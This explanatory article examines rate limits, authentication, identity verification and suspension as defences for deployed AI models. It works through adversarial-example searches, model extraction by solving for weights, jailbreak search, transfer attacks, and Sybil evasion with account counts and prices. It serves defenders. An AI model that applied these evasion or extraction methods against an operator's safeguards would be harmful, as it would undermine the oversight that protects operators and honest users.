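# Per-user request limits, authentication and suspension as defences for a deployed AI model under attack

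## Why an operator can cut off one user and keep serving the rest

An AI model that people use over the internet normally stays on the computers of the company that runs it (the operator). Users send requests and receive answers, and the operator decides who may send requests, how many, and for how long. Per-user request limits, authentication and suspension all depend on this control. They matter for security because many attacks on AI models consist entirely of requests. The attacker sends inputs, studies the answers, and sends better inputs, without having to break into any system.

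Suppose one user sends an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, thousands of pictures of the same dog that differ only by faint specks of colour. The user may be looking for a version that a person still sees as a dog but the classifier labels as something else, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) explained in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Near-identical pictures can also have a harmless source, such as a fixed security camera, an example that appears in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

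An operator that suspects a user of attacking its classifier can take no action and risk the attack succeeding, stop any attack by switching the classifier off for every customer, or suspend only that user. If the user turns out to be harmless, such as someone running a car-park camera, one customer has a grievance and the others are unaffected.

### What passes through the interface

An operator can cut off one user only because every request goes through an interface that the operator controls. A developer who wants to use the classifier opens an account, which the operator uses to count, limit and suspend that developer's requests. The account comes with a key, a secret string that the developer's software attaches to each request. The interface checks the key, looks up what the account may still do, passes the picture to the model and sends back the label. A request is one such call together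 with its answer (research papers often say "query").

Checking the key is a form of authentication, which establishes that a request comes from the account holder it claims to come from. To find out which real person or organisation is behind the account, the operator needs a separate check, called identity verification, which many services do not carry out. Some services have no accounts at all, so their operators have to guess from network addresses and device characteristics which requests come from the same user.

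The interface also keeps a log. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, lists what it may hold: the time of each request, a link to the user or session, the rate of requests, the input, the model version, the answer, and any filtering applied. Without the log, nobody could see anything odd about the dog pictures, since each is harmless by itself. Stateful detection means looking for an attack in a stored history of requests instead of judging each request alone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the system compares every new request with the stored ones and rejects the request or bans the account if a match is too close.

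These defences work only if the operator alone holds the model's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computer, where the operator has no account to suspend, no key to revoke and no log of what the attacker computes. An attacker with the parameters can also calculate which change to a picture will change its label, which is easier than finding it by trial and error.

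O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) make the same distinction in *Deployment corrections*, a paper on what AI companies should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They call restrictions on access "largely unenforceable" for open-source models, and theft of a model has the same effect as publication. If a business partner hosts a copy, the developer can still restrict access, but only if the partner has agreed to carry out its decisions. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to get that agreement in advance.

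Per-user measures apply to black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's answers but not its parameters, though they do not work against all such attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers who train a substitute model, use it to find a misleading input, and then send that input to the real target. This often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes. If the attacker built the substitute without querying the target, the operator sees only one request, which looks like any other.

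### Three attacks that depend on many requests

The dog pictures are part of a search for an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that its true content stays the same, but enough that the model misclassifies it. Given a picture x, the attacker wants a picture x′ within a small distance ε of it, d(x, x′) < ε, that the classifier f labels differently, f(x′) ≠ f(x).

In one method that Chen and colleagues studied, the attacker starts with a picture that the classifier already labels "truck" and moves it in small steps towards the picture of the dog, while keeping the label "truck". To find a direction for each step, the attacker sends a batch of random small variations and notes how the classifier labels them. If this works, the final picture looks like a dog but the classifier still labels it "truck". The variations have to be close together to give useful information about the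 direction, so the log fills up with near-copies.

When the model returns just a label, this attacker learns from each request only which side of the border between "truck" and "dog" the variation falls on. Many interfaces also return confidence scores, which measure how strongly the model favours each label. With these scores, the attacker can also tell whether a variation moved towards or away from the border, even when the label does not change. NIST divides black-box attacks on classifiers into decision-based attacks, which use only labels, and score-based attacks, which use confidence scores.

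With a language model the attacker usually wants a forbidden text and not a wrong label. Operators train these models, and often surround them with filters, to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what those safeguards should refuse. To search for one, the attacker tries a wording, reads the reply, and tries another. A flat refusal rules out one wording. A reply that complies halfway is more useful, since it suggests which part of the wording to keep. The results are worth saving, too: OWASP counts pairs of a successful attack and the unwanted output among the data from which attackers construct jailbreaks. (Some attackers skip the search and paste in a jailbreak that somebody else has found. They leave no long series of requests behind.)

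Model extraction aims at the model itself. The attacker collects answers and uses them to build a second model that behaves like the first. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this against the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, with models of their own standing in for the victims'. Their simplest case shows how much a single answer can give away. A logistic regression multiplies each of the d features of an input x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and turns the sum into a probability:

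p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The only secrets are the weights w and the constant β. Anyone who receives p can compute ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals w·x + β. Because the attacker chose x, each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 randomly chosen inputs are almost always enough to solve for all of them. If the operator withholds p and returns only the label, each answer reveals only whether w·x + β exceeds a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction still works in that case but takes more requests.

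When the target is a large language model, people call this kind of copying distillation. The attacker collects prompts and answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate the answers. The copying campaigns of 2026 used this method.

Tramèr and colleagues gave several reasons why someone might want a copy of a model. It saves paying for each request, and it may reveal something about the original's training data. It also lets an attacker prepare later attacks without facing per-user defences. Someone who wants to evade a spam filter, for example, can first extract the filter and then experiment on the copy, where the operator can't see or count the requests.

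### From blocking a user to shutting down the model

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, listed what an operator can do after releasing a model. They were concerned with the most capable models and unforeseen catastrophic uses, rather than smaller dangers such as a copied classifier. The list still applies to any model behind an interface.

An operator can start by restricting particular users. A blocklist names the people, groups or network addresses that the operator turns away. An allowlist names those who get more access than the rest, and in an emergency the operator can shut out everyone else. The operator can also limit how often people use the model, for example by capping the number of prompts per hour. Other measures restrict what the model can do or what people may do with it, which O'Brien and colleagues count as separate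 categories. The operator can shorten the text that the model takes into account at once, filter dangerous outputs, stop users from training the model further on their own data, cut its connection to the web and other tools, or forbid high-stakes applications. The last resort is shutdown, which can mean withdrawing the model from the market, cutting the power, or destroying the model.

An operator can block one account without affecting the others. A request limit also leaves other users unaffected if the operator counts each account's requests separately and sets the cap above what honest users need. Restrictions on capabilities, such as shortening the model's memory or removing a tool, affect everyone unless the operator applies them only to selected users, which O'Brien and colleagues also envisage. They warn that shutting the model down, which cuts off every user, can break the applications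 that customers have built on it, and that in some industries people could die as a result.

Some measures on the frequency list are harsher. O'Brien and colleagues include caps on the total number of users and on the number of applications, which exclude whoever comes after the cap is reached. In one of their invented scenarios, a company finds that unknown users are running harmful automated agents on its model. It lowers the hourly prompt limit for all customers except a few it has cleared in advance, such as emergency services, and keeps the lower limit for several months while it tracks down the culprits. Honest customers are restricted too, because the company could not tell at the start whose requests to limit. In another scenario, the company decides against keeping its allowlisted customers connected during a shutdown because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts,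 a risk that depends on how strong the authentication is.

An operator faces the same problem when its customer has users of its own. A company that builds a chat application on OpenAI's models may send requests for thousands of people through one organisation's account. If enough of those requests look dangerous, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, including users who did nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of its developer documentation, says developers can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI can then block that identifier and keep serving the organisation's other users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the identifier by scrambling a username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI can also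 suspend the individual user temporarily, after warnings and human review. The identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI can act only against the whole organisation.

### The argument in four premises

Someone who relies on per-user measures to stop an attack, and expects everyone else to keep working, has to believe four things:

1. An attack needs many more requests than honest work does.
2. The operator can tie requests to a user for whom a new identity is costly.
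3. The attack shows in the requests before it succeeds.
4. Suspending suspects harms few honest users.

Request limits don't work if an attack needs no more requests than an ordinary customer sends in an afternoon, because any cap low enough to stop the attack would also stop the customer. They are also weaker if accounts are free, because an attacker can open ten and get ten times the allowance. Security researchers call using many accounts to get around per-account limits a Sybil attack.

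Suspension also depends on the second premise because, as OpenAI tells its developers, blocking a user achieves little if that user can open a new account. It depends on the third premise too. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling that person's account may be enough on the first day, but it can't contain the design once it has circulated.

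Chen and colleagues relied on the second and third premises when they measured their own defence. They assumed that opening an account takes some money or effort, such as paying a fee or supplying a valid phone number or credit card, and that the operator cancels an account as soon as it detects an attack in progress. They then counted how many times the attacker is detected before succeeding. Each detection forces the attacker to open another account, so the attacker's total cost is roughly the number of detections multiplied by the price of an account. The defence is therefore weak if accounts are free or if the attacker needs only one.

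The fourth premise concerns honest users, such as the owner of the car-park camera. A false positive is an honest request or user that the operator wrongly flags as an attack. False positives matter here because the reason for preferring suspension to shutdown was to spare honest users. The fourth premise is also in tension with the third. To act before the attack succeeds, the operator has to judge from a shorter history, and a few pictures from an attacker may look no different from a few pictures from a camera.

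## Limits on how many requests each user may make

A request limit is the crudest per-user measure. The interface counts each account's requests and rejects any above a cap, whether they come from an attacker or a busy customer, so the operator doesn't need to know what an attack looks like. How much the limit helps depends on how many more requests an attack needs than honest work does.

### How the interface counts

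The simplest way to enforce a limit of, say, 60 requests a minute is a fixed window. The interface counts each account's requests, refuses any more once the count reaches 60, and resets the count to zero at the start of the next minute. This takes almost no memory, but a user can exceed the limit by sending requests just before and just after a reset. For example, a user who sends 60 requests in the last second before noon and 60 more in the first second after it gets 120 requests through in two seconds.

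A sliding window ensures that no 60-second period contains more than 60 accepted requests. The interface stores a timestamp for every request it accepts. When a new request arrives, the interface deletes all timestamps more than 60 seconds old and accepts the request only if fewer than 60 remain. This requires storing up to 60 timestamps per account instead of one number. An approximation that needs less storage keeps just two counters, for the current minute and the previous one, and gives the previous minute less weight as the current minute passes. Fifteen seconds into a minute, for example, the interface adds three quarters of the previous minute's count to the current count.

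The token bucket allows short bursts while limiting the long-run rate. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds at most B tokens, and each request uses one. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full, and the interface refuses any request that comes while the bucket is empty. Suppose B is 100 and r is 10 a minute. A developer with a full bucket can send 100 requests at once, then one more every six seconds. An empty bucket takes ten minutes without requests to refill.

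The bucket puts a floor under the length of an attack. An account starts with at most B tokens and receives at most rt more in time t, so it can send at most B + rt requests. An attack that needs Q requests from one account therefore takes at least

t = (Q − B) / r

With the numbers above, 10,000 requests take at least 990 minutes, compared with 1,000 minutes without the initial burst. B therefore has little effect on a long attack, but an attack that needs no more than B requests can finish immediately. Using a window instead of a bucket also makes little difference to a long attack, because a window that allows L requests per period W also limits the long-run rate, to L/W.

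An operator can apply several limits together, and an attack then takes at least as long as it would under the most restrictive one alone. Under limits of 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, a user sending requests as fast as allowed reaches the daily cap after about 17 minutes and has to wait for the next day. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In the ATLAS entry on request limits (AML.M0004, revised in July 2026), MITRE advises operators to cap the short-term rate, bursts and simultaneous requests, and to add longer-term quotas.

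### Requests, text, money and lifetime totals

Requests to a language model vary in size much more than requests to an image classifier. They range from a one-line question to an entire book with an instruction to summarise it, so the operator has reason to cap the amount of text as well as the number of requests. Text is usually measured in tokens, which here are fragments of words rather than the tokens in the bucket. The time formula still works if Q and B stand for amounts of text and r for the amount allowed per minute.

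An attacker who tries thousands of short wordings in search of a jailbreak will probably hit a cap on requests before a cap on the amount of text, while one who collects long answers to train a copy of the model will run into the text cap.

A spending cap covers both, at least roughly, if the operator charges by use. It also protects the account holder. MITRE's catalogue includes a case in which criminals used stolen credentials to reach language models on cloud services and set up a relay that could give others access. Researchers at the security company Sysdig estimated the victim's worst-case losses at $46,000 a day for a single model. A daily cap of $100 would have limited the loss to that amount each day.

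All of these allowances refill, so a patient attacker eventually gets as many requests as the attack needs. A lifetime total doesn't refill, so if an account may only ever send N requests, an attacker can't use it alone to complete an attack that needs a larger number, Q. Loyal customers also eventually reach any fixed total, so lifetime totals suit free trials and test accounts better than paying customers. The attacker can still continue from other accounts, and needs about Q/N in all, so the protection depends on what an account costs.

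### Eight minutes or fifteen days

While testing their detection system, Chen and colleagues ran two well-known attacks against an image classifier that returned only labels. One needed an average of 325,200 requests to produce an adversarial example and the other needed 14,720, and both succeeded every time. At the time, Google's Cloud Vision service allowed each user 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the longer attack would take about three hours and the shorter one about eight minutes. Under a limit of 1,000 requests a day, the attacks would take about 325 days and 15 days.

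These times combine request counts from one system with a limit from another. Chen and colleagues attacked their own classifier, which sorted pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, and Google's service might have taken more or fewer requests to fool. The counts also varied widely. The shorter attack took 14,720 requests on average, plus or minus 8,923, so it would succeed on some pictures within six days even at 1,000 requests a day. Money would not have been much of an obstacle, since Google charged $1.50 per thousand requests, or about $490 for the longer attack and $22 for the shorter.

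A limit of 1,000 requests a day would be too low for the car-park camera if it sends one picture a second, or 86,400 a day. A cap high enough for the camera also lets an attacker complete the shorter attack in just over four hours and the longer one in less than four days. More generally, if everyone has the same cap and the heaviest honest user sends H requests a day, the cap can't be lower than H, so an attacker who needs Q requests can finish in about Q/H days. The first premise is true if we compare these attacks with a developer who labels a few hundred pictures a day, but for the shorter attack it is plainly false if we compare it with the camera.

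An operator can do better by giving accounts different caps. If the camera's owner gets 86,400 requests a day and a new developer gets 1,000, the attacker has to obtain an account with a large allowance, by posing as a heavy user or taking over a real one's account. OWASP advises operators to base their thresholds on usage data or expected workload, and accepts that lower limits may make the service worse for honest users. It also allows exceptions where a limit would block something essential, such as a model that dispatches ambulances or a security monitor that has to examine all traffic. Some systems hardly need an artificial limit, such as a model that reads medical scans, which may receive only as many requests as the scanners produce.

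OWASP suggests that operators estimate how many requests an attack needs and calculate how long a rate limit would delay it. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes 167 hours, or about seven days, at one request a minute. OWASP thinks this delay may reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, especially if the operator is also looking for attacks. The delay helps if somebody notices the attack or the operator replaces the model during that week; otherwise, the attacker still gets the same adversarial example, a week later.

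### Limits meant for overload

Operators also limit requests to keep the service available and control spending, a separate concern from adversarial examples and copying. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes attackers who flood an AI system with ordinary requests to exhaust its capacity or drive up its costs. Legitimate users then wait longer or get no answer. If the system adds computers automatically as demand rises, the service may stay up while the operator's bill grows.

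To prevent a flood, the operator has to cap requests per second at a level the machines can handle. Someone searching for an adversarial example at one request a minute stays below any such cap. To slow that person down, the operator has to limit total requests over days or weeks, based on how many requests attacks need. OWASP makes much the same distinction, explaining that conventional rate limiting protects performance, whereas for AI models the main purpose is to hinder experimentation, with stability and lower costs as extra benefits. An operator who already has a limit for capacity reasons therefore can't assume that it does anything against the attacks described here, and should check it with the time formula.

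Official guidance offers little help in choosing the size of the limit. Provision 6.2 of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers who follow the code to protect any interface they offer to outside customers against attacks on the AI system. It gives a limit on the rate of access as an example of a suitable control. The limit is meant to make it harder to reverse engineer the model or to poison it quickly (corrupt what it learns by feeding it malicious data). The European standards body ETSI adopted the provision in the same words in *EN 304 223* (2025).

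The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives advice for four imaginary organisations. The one that runs a large language model platform should allow "X requests per minute per user" to prevent bulk extraction of the model's answers. A company with a chatbot built on somebody else's model should limit requests to the chatbot so that attackers can't use it to reach the underlying model. For an organisation that gives its model away, rate limits are "not applicable". The guide doesn't give a value for X, which is reasonable because the right value depends on both the attack and the customers. But a developer could follow this advice and still set a limit that lets an attack succeed in eight minutes.

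OWASP makes two recommendations that the UK documents don't make in this provision. Whenever an account exceeds its limit, the operator should log the event and possibly investigate. The operator should also consider a cap on the total requests from all users, to catch an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts. But once the attacker's accounts use up that total, honest users are cut off too, which is the problem that per-user measures were meant to solve.

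### How many requests attacks need

OWASP's guide contains rough planning figures. They are orders of magnitude without success rates, but they are enough to compare with a cap of 1,000 requests a day.

| Attack | Requests, according to OWASP | Fits into one day at 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an adversarial example, or reconstructing training data, with no knowledge of the model | Thousands | No |
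| The same with full knowledge of the model | Typically about a tenth as many | Often |
| Adversarial patch (a change confined to a small part of the input) | Tens | Yes |
| Finding out whether particular records were in the training data | One to many | Depends on how many records |
| Manipulating a language model or getting sensitive training data out of it | Dozens to hundreds | Yes |
| Copying a model by collecting its answers | Grows with the variety of possible inputs | Rarely, for a complex model |
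| Attack prepared on a similar model | None | Yes |

The number of requests an attack needs means little without its success rate. Chen and colleagues also tested versions of the attack modified to escape their detection system. The original had needed 325,200 requests. One modified version used about 13,500 and succeeded in 55 per cent of cases, and another used about 13,400 and succeeded in 76 per cent. The modifications cut the number of requests by more than nine tenths but made the attack fail more often. A daily cap that would have stretched the original attack over most of a year would have delayed the modified versions by only about two weeks.

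Another attack in their experiments did part of its work on the attacker's own model and used 8,192 requests per attempt. It succeeded only 14 per cent of the time, and failed attempts also count towards the limit, so each success would take about 58,500 requests on average, assuming the attacker has many pictures and doesn't mind which one works. This attack also had an easier goal, because it aimed for the classifier's next most likely label, while the other attacks had to reach a randomly chosen one.

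No usable request limit can stop an attacker who only wants to see the model make a mistake. Chen and colleagues' classifier was right 92 per cent of the time, so such an attacker can send it ordinary pictures and expect an error after about 13. A limit helps only when the attacker wants a particular input misclassified, such as a specific photo of a dog or a specific spam message, and insists on changing it only slightly.

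The number of requests needed to extract a model depends on the model. An attacker can copy a logistic regression with d features from d + 1 answers if the operator returns exact probabilities. For colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so the attacker would need 3,073 requests, or just over three days at 1,000 a day. Neural networks are harder to copy. According to Chen and colleagues, building a substitute model, like searching by request, usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. At 1,000 a day, that would take from a few weeks to more than a year.

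A large language model has no comparable point at which copying is complete, because no set of prompts covers everything people might ask. A partial copy can still be useful, and an attacker who wants a model that answers tax questions needs far fewer answers than one who wants to match the original at everything. A request limit therefore mostly determines how much an attacker can copy from one account in a given time, and it is hard to say what cap would make copying pointless.

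Jailbreak searches are the hardest case for the first premise. Consider an attacker who simply keeps trying, with a probability p that any one attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one attempt in a thousand works, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. With a limit of 100 requests a day, 1,000 attempts would take ten days and 3,000 would take a month. But real attackers learn from the replies, so their later attempts are better than their first. OWASP estimates that attacks that manipulate a language model take only dozens to hundreds of inputs. A talkative user might send as many in a working day, so a cap low enough to hinder these attacks would also hinder that user.

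Even such a cap would only slow down whoever finds a new jailbreak, and would do nothing about those who paste it in afterwards.

### Attacks prepared on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a substitute model, where no request limit applies, to search for an adversarial example (an input that misleads the model). The attacker then sends the finished picture to the deployed model, and the operator counts only one request.

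Chen and colleagues measured how often pictures altered to fool a substitute model also fooled the target. They trained the substitute on the same pictures as the target and with the same settings, to give the attacker every advantage. When any wrong label would do, 74 per cent of the altered pictures fooled the target with one method and 59 per cent with another. When the attacker wanted a specific wrong label, 19 per cent produced it. An attacker with several pictures to choose from would therefore need one or two requests on average for any wrong label and about five for a specific one. An attacker who had to train the substitute on different pictures would probably need more, but could still need far fewer than 14,720.

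The operator can also make the model itself harder to fool. Chen and colleagues retrained theirs using ensemble adversarial training, an existing technique that uses adversarial examples made with several other models. Transfer attacks then succeeded 14 to 16 per cent of the time when aiming for any wrong label, and 1 per cent of the time when aiming for a specific one. However, the share of ordinary pictures that the model mislabelled rose from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent. Even at a 1 per cent success rate, an attacker needs only about 100 requests for each success, well within a limit of 1,000 a day.

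Both MITRE and OWASP acknowledge this gap in their advice on request limits. MITRE warns that limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests or that run against an offline model. Limits are somewhat more effective if the attacker has no suitable model to practise on, such as a downloadable substitute, and has to build one from the target's answers, because each answer counts towards the limit.

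## Tying requests to a person or organisation

The delays calculated so far apply to an attacker with one account. To keep an attacker from multiplying the request allowance by opening more accounts, the operator has to recognise that several accounts belong to one person, or make each account difficult or expensive to get.

### Authentication, identity verification and authorisation

An operator can serve the wrong person even when the identity check, authentication and authorisation all work as designed. For example, a developer might open an account, show a passport and receive a key, which a thief copies a month later. The identity check was accurate, and the thief's requests pass authentication because they carry the right key. They also pass authorisation, the check on what an account may do, because the developer's account has permission to use the model.

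An anonymous user who signs in with a hardware key is hard to impersonate, but the operator can't tell whether the same person has other accounts. A person whose identity has been verified may still not be permitted access. OpenAI tells individuals who apply to Daybreak, its access programme for security work, that securing their account and passing an identity check do not guarantee approval.

Among identity verification, authentication and authorisation, only the first can stop one person from opening ten accounts. Authentication keeps other people from using the holder's account. Authorisation sets the account's allowance and the models it can use, which determine how useful the account is to an attacker.

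### What an operator can count by

OWASP recommends counting requests by user, key or session, and by network address or device only as a fallback.

A network address identifies the connection a request came through but gives little information about who sent it. Attackers can get more addresses cheaply from proxy services, which relay traffic through other people's connections. Many honest users may also share one address. If 200 people at a university use the classifier through an address limited to 1,000 requests a day, that allows five requests each, and one student searching for an adversarial example can use up the whole allowance. Raising the limit to 200,000 would allow 1,000 requests each, but the same student could then complete a 14,720-request attack in a day. Blocking the address because of that student would also cut off the other 199 people.

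Limits on sign-ups run into the same difficulty. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an AI video company that offered free trials. In one month, Kirk's team at Okta, a company that sells login software, logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 IP addresses. Spread evenly, that is about 14 attempts per address per day, which a university might produce in the first week of term. The email addresses were clearer evidence of the attack, since many came from disposable domains. An operator who requires people to sign in can count the users behind a shared IP address separately and treat the address as one clue among several.

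An API key shows only that the sender has the secret string. Account holders can often create more keys for free, so a limit per key does little to restrict them unless the account has a limit too. When a company shares one key, a single employee's faulty script can use up everyone's allowance.

A payment card shows that a bank will honour a charge. The bank has probably checked who its customer is, but one person can hold several cards, and criminals use stolen ones. Requiring a card excludes people who don't have one. Allowing only one account per card would also force unrelated projects in a university department to share an account if they pay with the same card.

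To verify a phone number, the operator texts a code to it and the user types the code in. This proves that the user could read a message sent to that number at that moment. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes sellers who run banks of SIM cards to receive these codes, and introduces an index of their prices. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, which businesses can buy by the thousand. This makes fraud harder but also shuts out honest users whose only number is virtual.

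An identity document ties an account to a person more firmly. Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. An attacker who wants a second identity then needs a second person or a convincing forgery. But people can be paid or tricked into providing a selfie, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that parts of the trade in model access may exploit people who provide biometric data. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, so the check excludes someone whose only valid driving licence is on their phone.

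The check also doesn't establish who uses the account afterwards. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) covered an investigation by Resistant AI, a fraud-detection company, into bank accounts that people sell after passing the identity check. The sellers hand over the login, any linked email account and the documents used for the check.

To verify an organisation, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, plus the applicant's own ID. One person can register several companies, so OpenAI added a waiting period to its own check. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an attacker with one passport can verify about four a year. The rule also delays honest people who run several organisations, as a developer complained in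 *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum. A verified organisation counts as one user, however many people work there.

### The Sybil attack

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave that name to the forging of multiple identities by one party. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers owned by strangers work together. A user of such a network might store copies of a file on three remote computers in case one fails or has a hostile owner. If one attacker is posing as all three, the extra copies give no protection.

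Douceur showed that without a central, trusted authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic conditions. Two strangers can prove directly that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. An attacker whose computer is ten times as powerful as the weakest honest participant's can then pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by solving one puzzle, registering, and using the same computer for the next.

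Customers of an AI service sign up at different times, so a puzzle at registration would add only a little work per account. Phone checks have the same weakness, because the attacker needs the number only until the code arrives, and sellers can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, according to University of Cambridge researchers. If the operator asked for a new code every month, the attacker would have to keep paying for the number. Douceur proposed something similar for storage, where each participant would repeatedly have to prove that it still holds the data it received.

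The alternative is to rely on an authority. The operator has full control over its accounts but doesn't know who holds them, so it uses phone companies, banks and governments to identify people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that he gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive at scale. The authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

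### How many accounts an attack needs

An attacker who divides Q requests equally among m accounts has to send only Q/m from each, so the minimum time under a token bucket becomes

t = (Q/m − B) / r

The shorter attack in the experiments of Chen and colleagues takes Q = 14,720 requests. If the refill rate r is 1,000 requests a day and the burst allowance B is 100, one account needs 14.6 days and ten accounts need 1.4 days. With 200 accounts, none has to send more than 74 requests, which is within the burst allowance, so the limit causes no delay. Each step of the attack depends on earlier answers, but it doesn't matter which account received them, so the attacker can use up one account and move on to the next.

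Reducing the burst allowance hardly helps. With B = 10, the 200 accounts still finish in about an hour and a half. An attacker who can wait also needs far fewer accounts. To finish within T days takes

m = Q / (B + rT)

accounts, rounded up, which is 14 for one day. Once the attacker has enough accounts, the main obstacle is their price multiplied by m.

Rashid and Such (2023) assumed that attackers can control many accounts and network addresses, so *MalProtect*, their system for protecting malware classifiers, checks the pooled requests of all users for attacks.

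### What accounts cost

The University of Cambridge's index tracks what sellers charge to verify a new account by phone on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 for the United States, $0.10 for the United Kingdom and $4.93 for Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent, largely because virtual and physical SIM cards differ in how often they work. At a 21 per cent success rate, a $0.26 check costs about $1.24 per working account.

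*SecuritySnack* (2026), by DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, surveyed websites that claim to sell ready-made accounts. One offered accounts with Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through which customers can also use AI models, for $30 to $70 each. Another offered TikTok accounts for about $3.20 each, including some that had supposedly passed China's real-name check.

| What the attacker buys | Price each | 14 accounts | 200 accounts |
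|---|---|---|---|
| Phone check, UK number | $0.10 | $1 | $20 |
| Phone check, US number | $0.26 | $4 | $52 |
| TikTok account | $3.20 | $45 | $640 |
| Phone check, Japanese number | $4.93 | $69 | $986 |
| AWS account | $30–70 | $420–980 | $6,000–14,000 |

These prices are only a rough guide to what someone attacking an AI model would pay. The phone-check prices are for social media and shopping platforms, and the prices for finished accounts are asking prices for accounts that may not work. One shop in the survey advertised ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accounts, but DomainTools gave no price for them. Still, if an AI service requires only a phone check, 14 accounts with American numbers would cost $4, less than the $22 that Google would have charged for the requests.

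The attacker can also reuse the accounts. At 1,000 requests a day each, 200 accounts allow about 13 attacks of this size a day until the operator suspends them. A high price per account deters an attacker much more if the operator suspends accounts quickly.

Free credits can make a new account profitable. Kirk described a service called Poison Claude that sold cheap access to Anthropic's models by collecting the $100 credits that AWS gives as a bonus. If a seller's $30 account came with such a credit, the buyer would get $70 more in credit than they paid. Operators who want accounts to be expensive therefore have to be careful about what they give new customers, although free trials also attract honest ones.

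### When the user is not the account holder

An attacker can avoid the cost of new identities by using somebody else's account. According to Kirk, a software architect received a $25,000 bill in April 2026 for AI use he had never authorised. One organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and contained the fraud.

Such thefts don't require a password. After a user logs in, the service issues a session token, which the browser or app attaches to later requests so the user doesn't have to log in each time. According to Gizmodo's *There's a new black market just for stolen ChatGPT and Claude logins*, whoever copies the token before it expires takes over the logged-in session. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code or a hardware key, doesn't help, because the real user has already supplied that proof. Kirk's team found thousands of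 unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys, in data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. The data appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026.

Kirk recommends watching for sessions whose circumstances suddenly change, ending them remotely, capping the use of each key, and accepting keys only from known network addresses. Okta sells software for some of this, but the advice makes sense without Okta's software. If the operator revokes only the stolen key or session, the architect can log in again and carry on working, whereas suspending the account would cut off the architect as well as the thief.

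Resellers also put other people behind an account, but with the account holder's cooperation. The reseller Poison Claude passed its customers' prompts to Anthropic's models and returned the answers. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. The model's operator sees only the reseller's accounts, in which one person's attack may be mixed with the ordinary work of hundreds. The reseller can read every prompt and answer, and ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* pointed out that it can sell the prompts to people who want to distil the model.

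Okta reported its findings to Anthropic and the cloud companies involved. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic has introduced identity checks for some new accounts and is building systems to recognise abuse that originates in Asian time zones. A time zone identifies people even less precisely than a network address does. Honest customers in Tokyo can share one with resellers, so a time zone can justify a closer look at an account but is hardly enough to suspend it.

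The operator also cannot distinguish between a legitimate business's users unless the business attaches safety identifiers to its requests, as OpenAI recommends. Intermediaries have begun to support these identifiers. Vercel runs a gateway that forwards requests to several AI companies, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers can pass an identifier for each end user to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

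The identifier is only as reliable as the developer's own account system. OpenAI accepts a session identifier for visitors who haven't logged in, and a visitor may be able to get a new one by opening a new browser window. A dishonest developer could also invent identifiers, although OpenAI could still suspend the organisation's own account. Mistaken blocks are difficult to correct, because OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

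### Vetted access to the most capable models

Large providers now require stronger proof of identity from people who want to use their most capable models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI began in April 2025 with Verified Organisation status, which developers need for some advanced models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since created separate programmes for computer security, where a request for code that exploits a flaw, for example, may come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to find flaws before criminals do.

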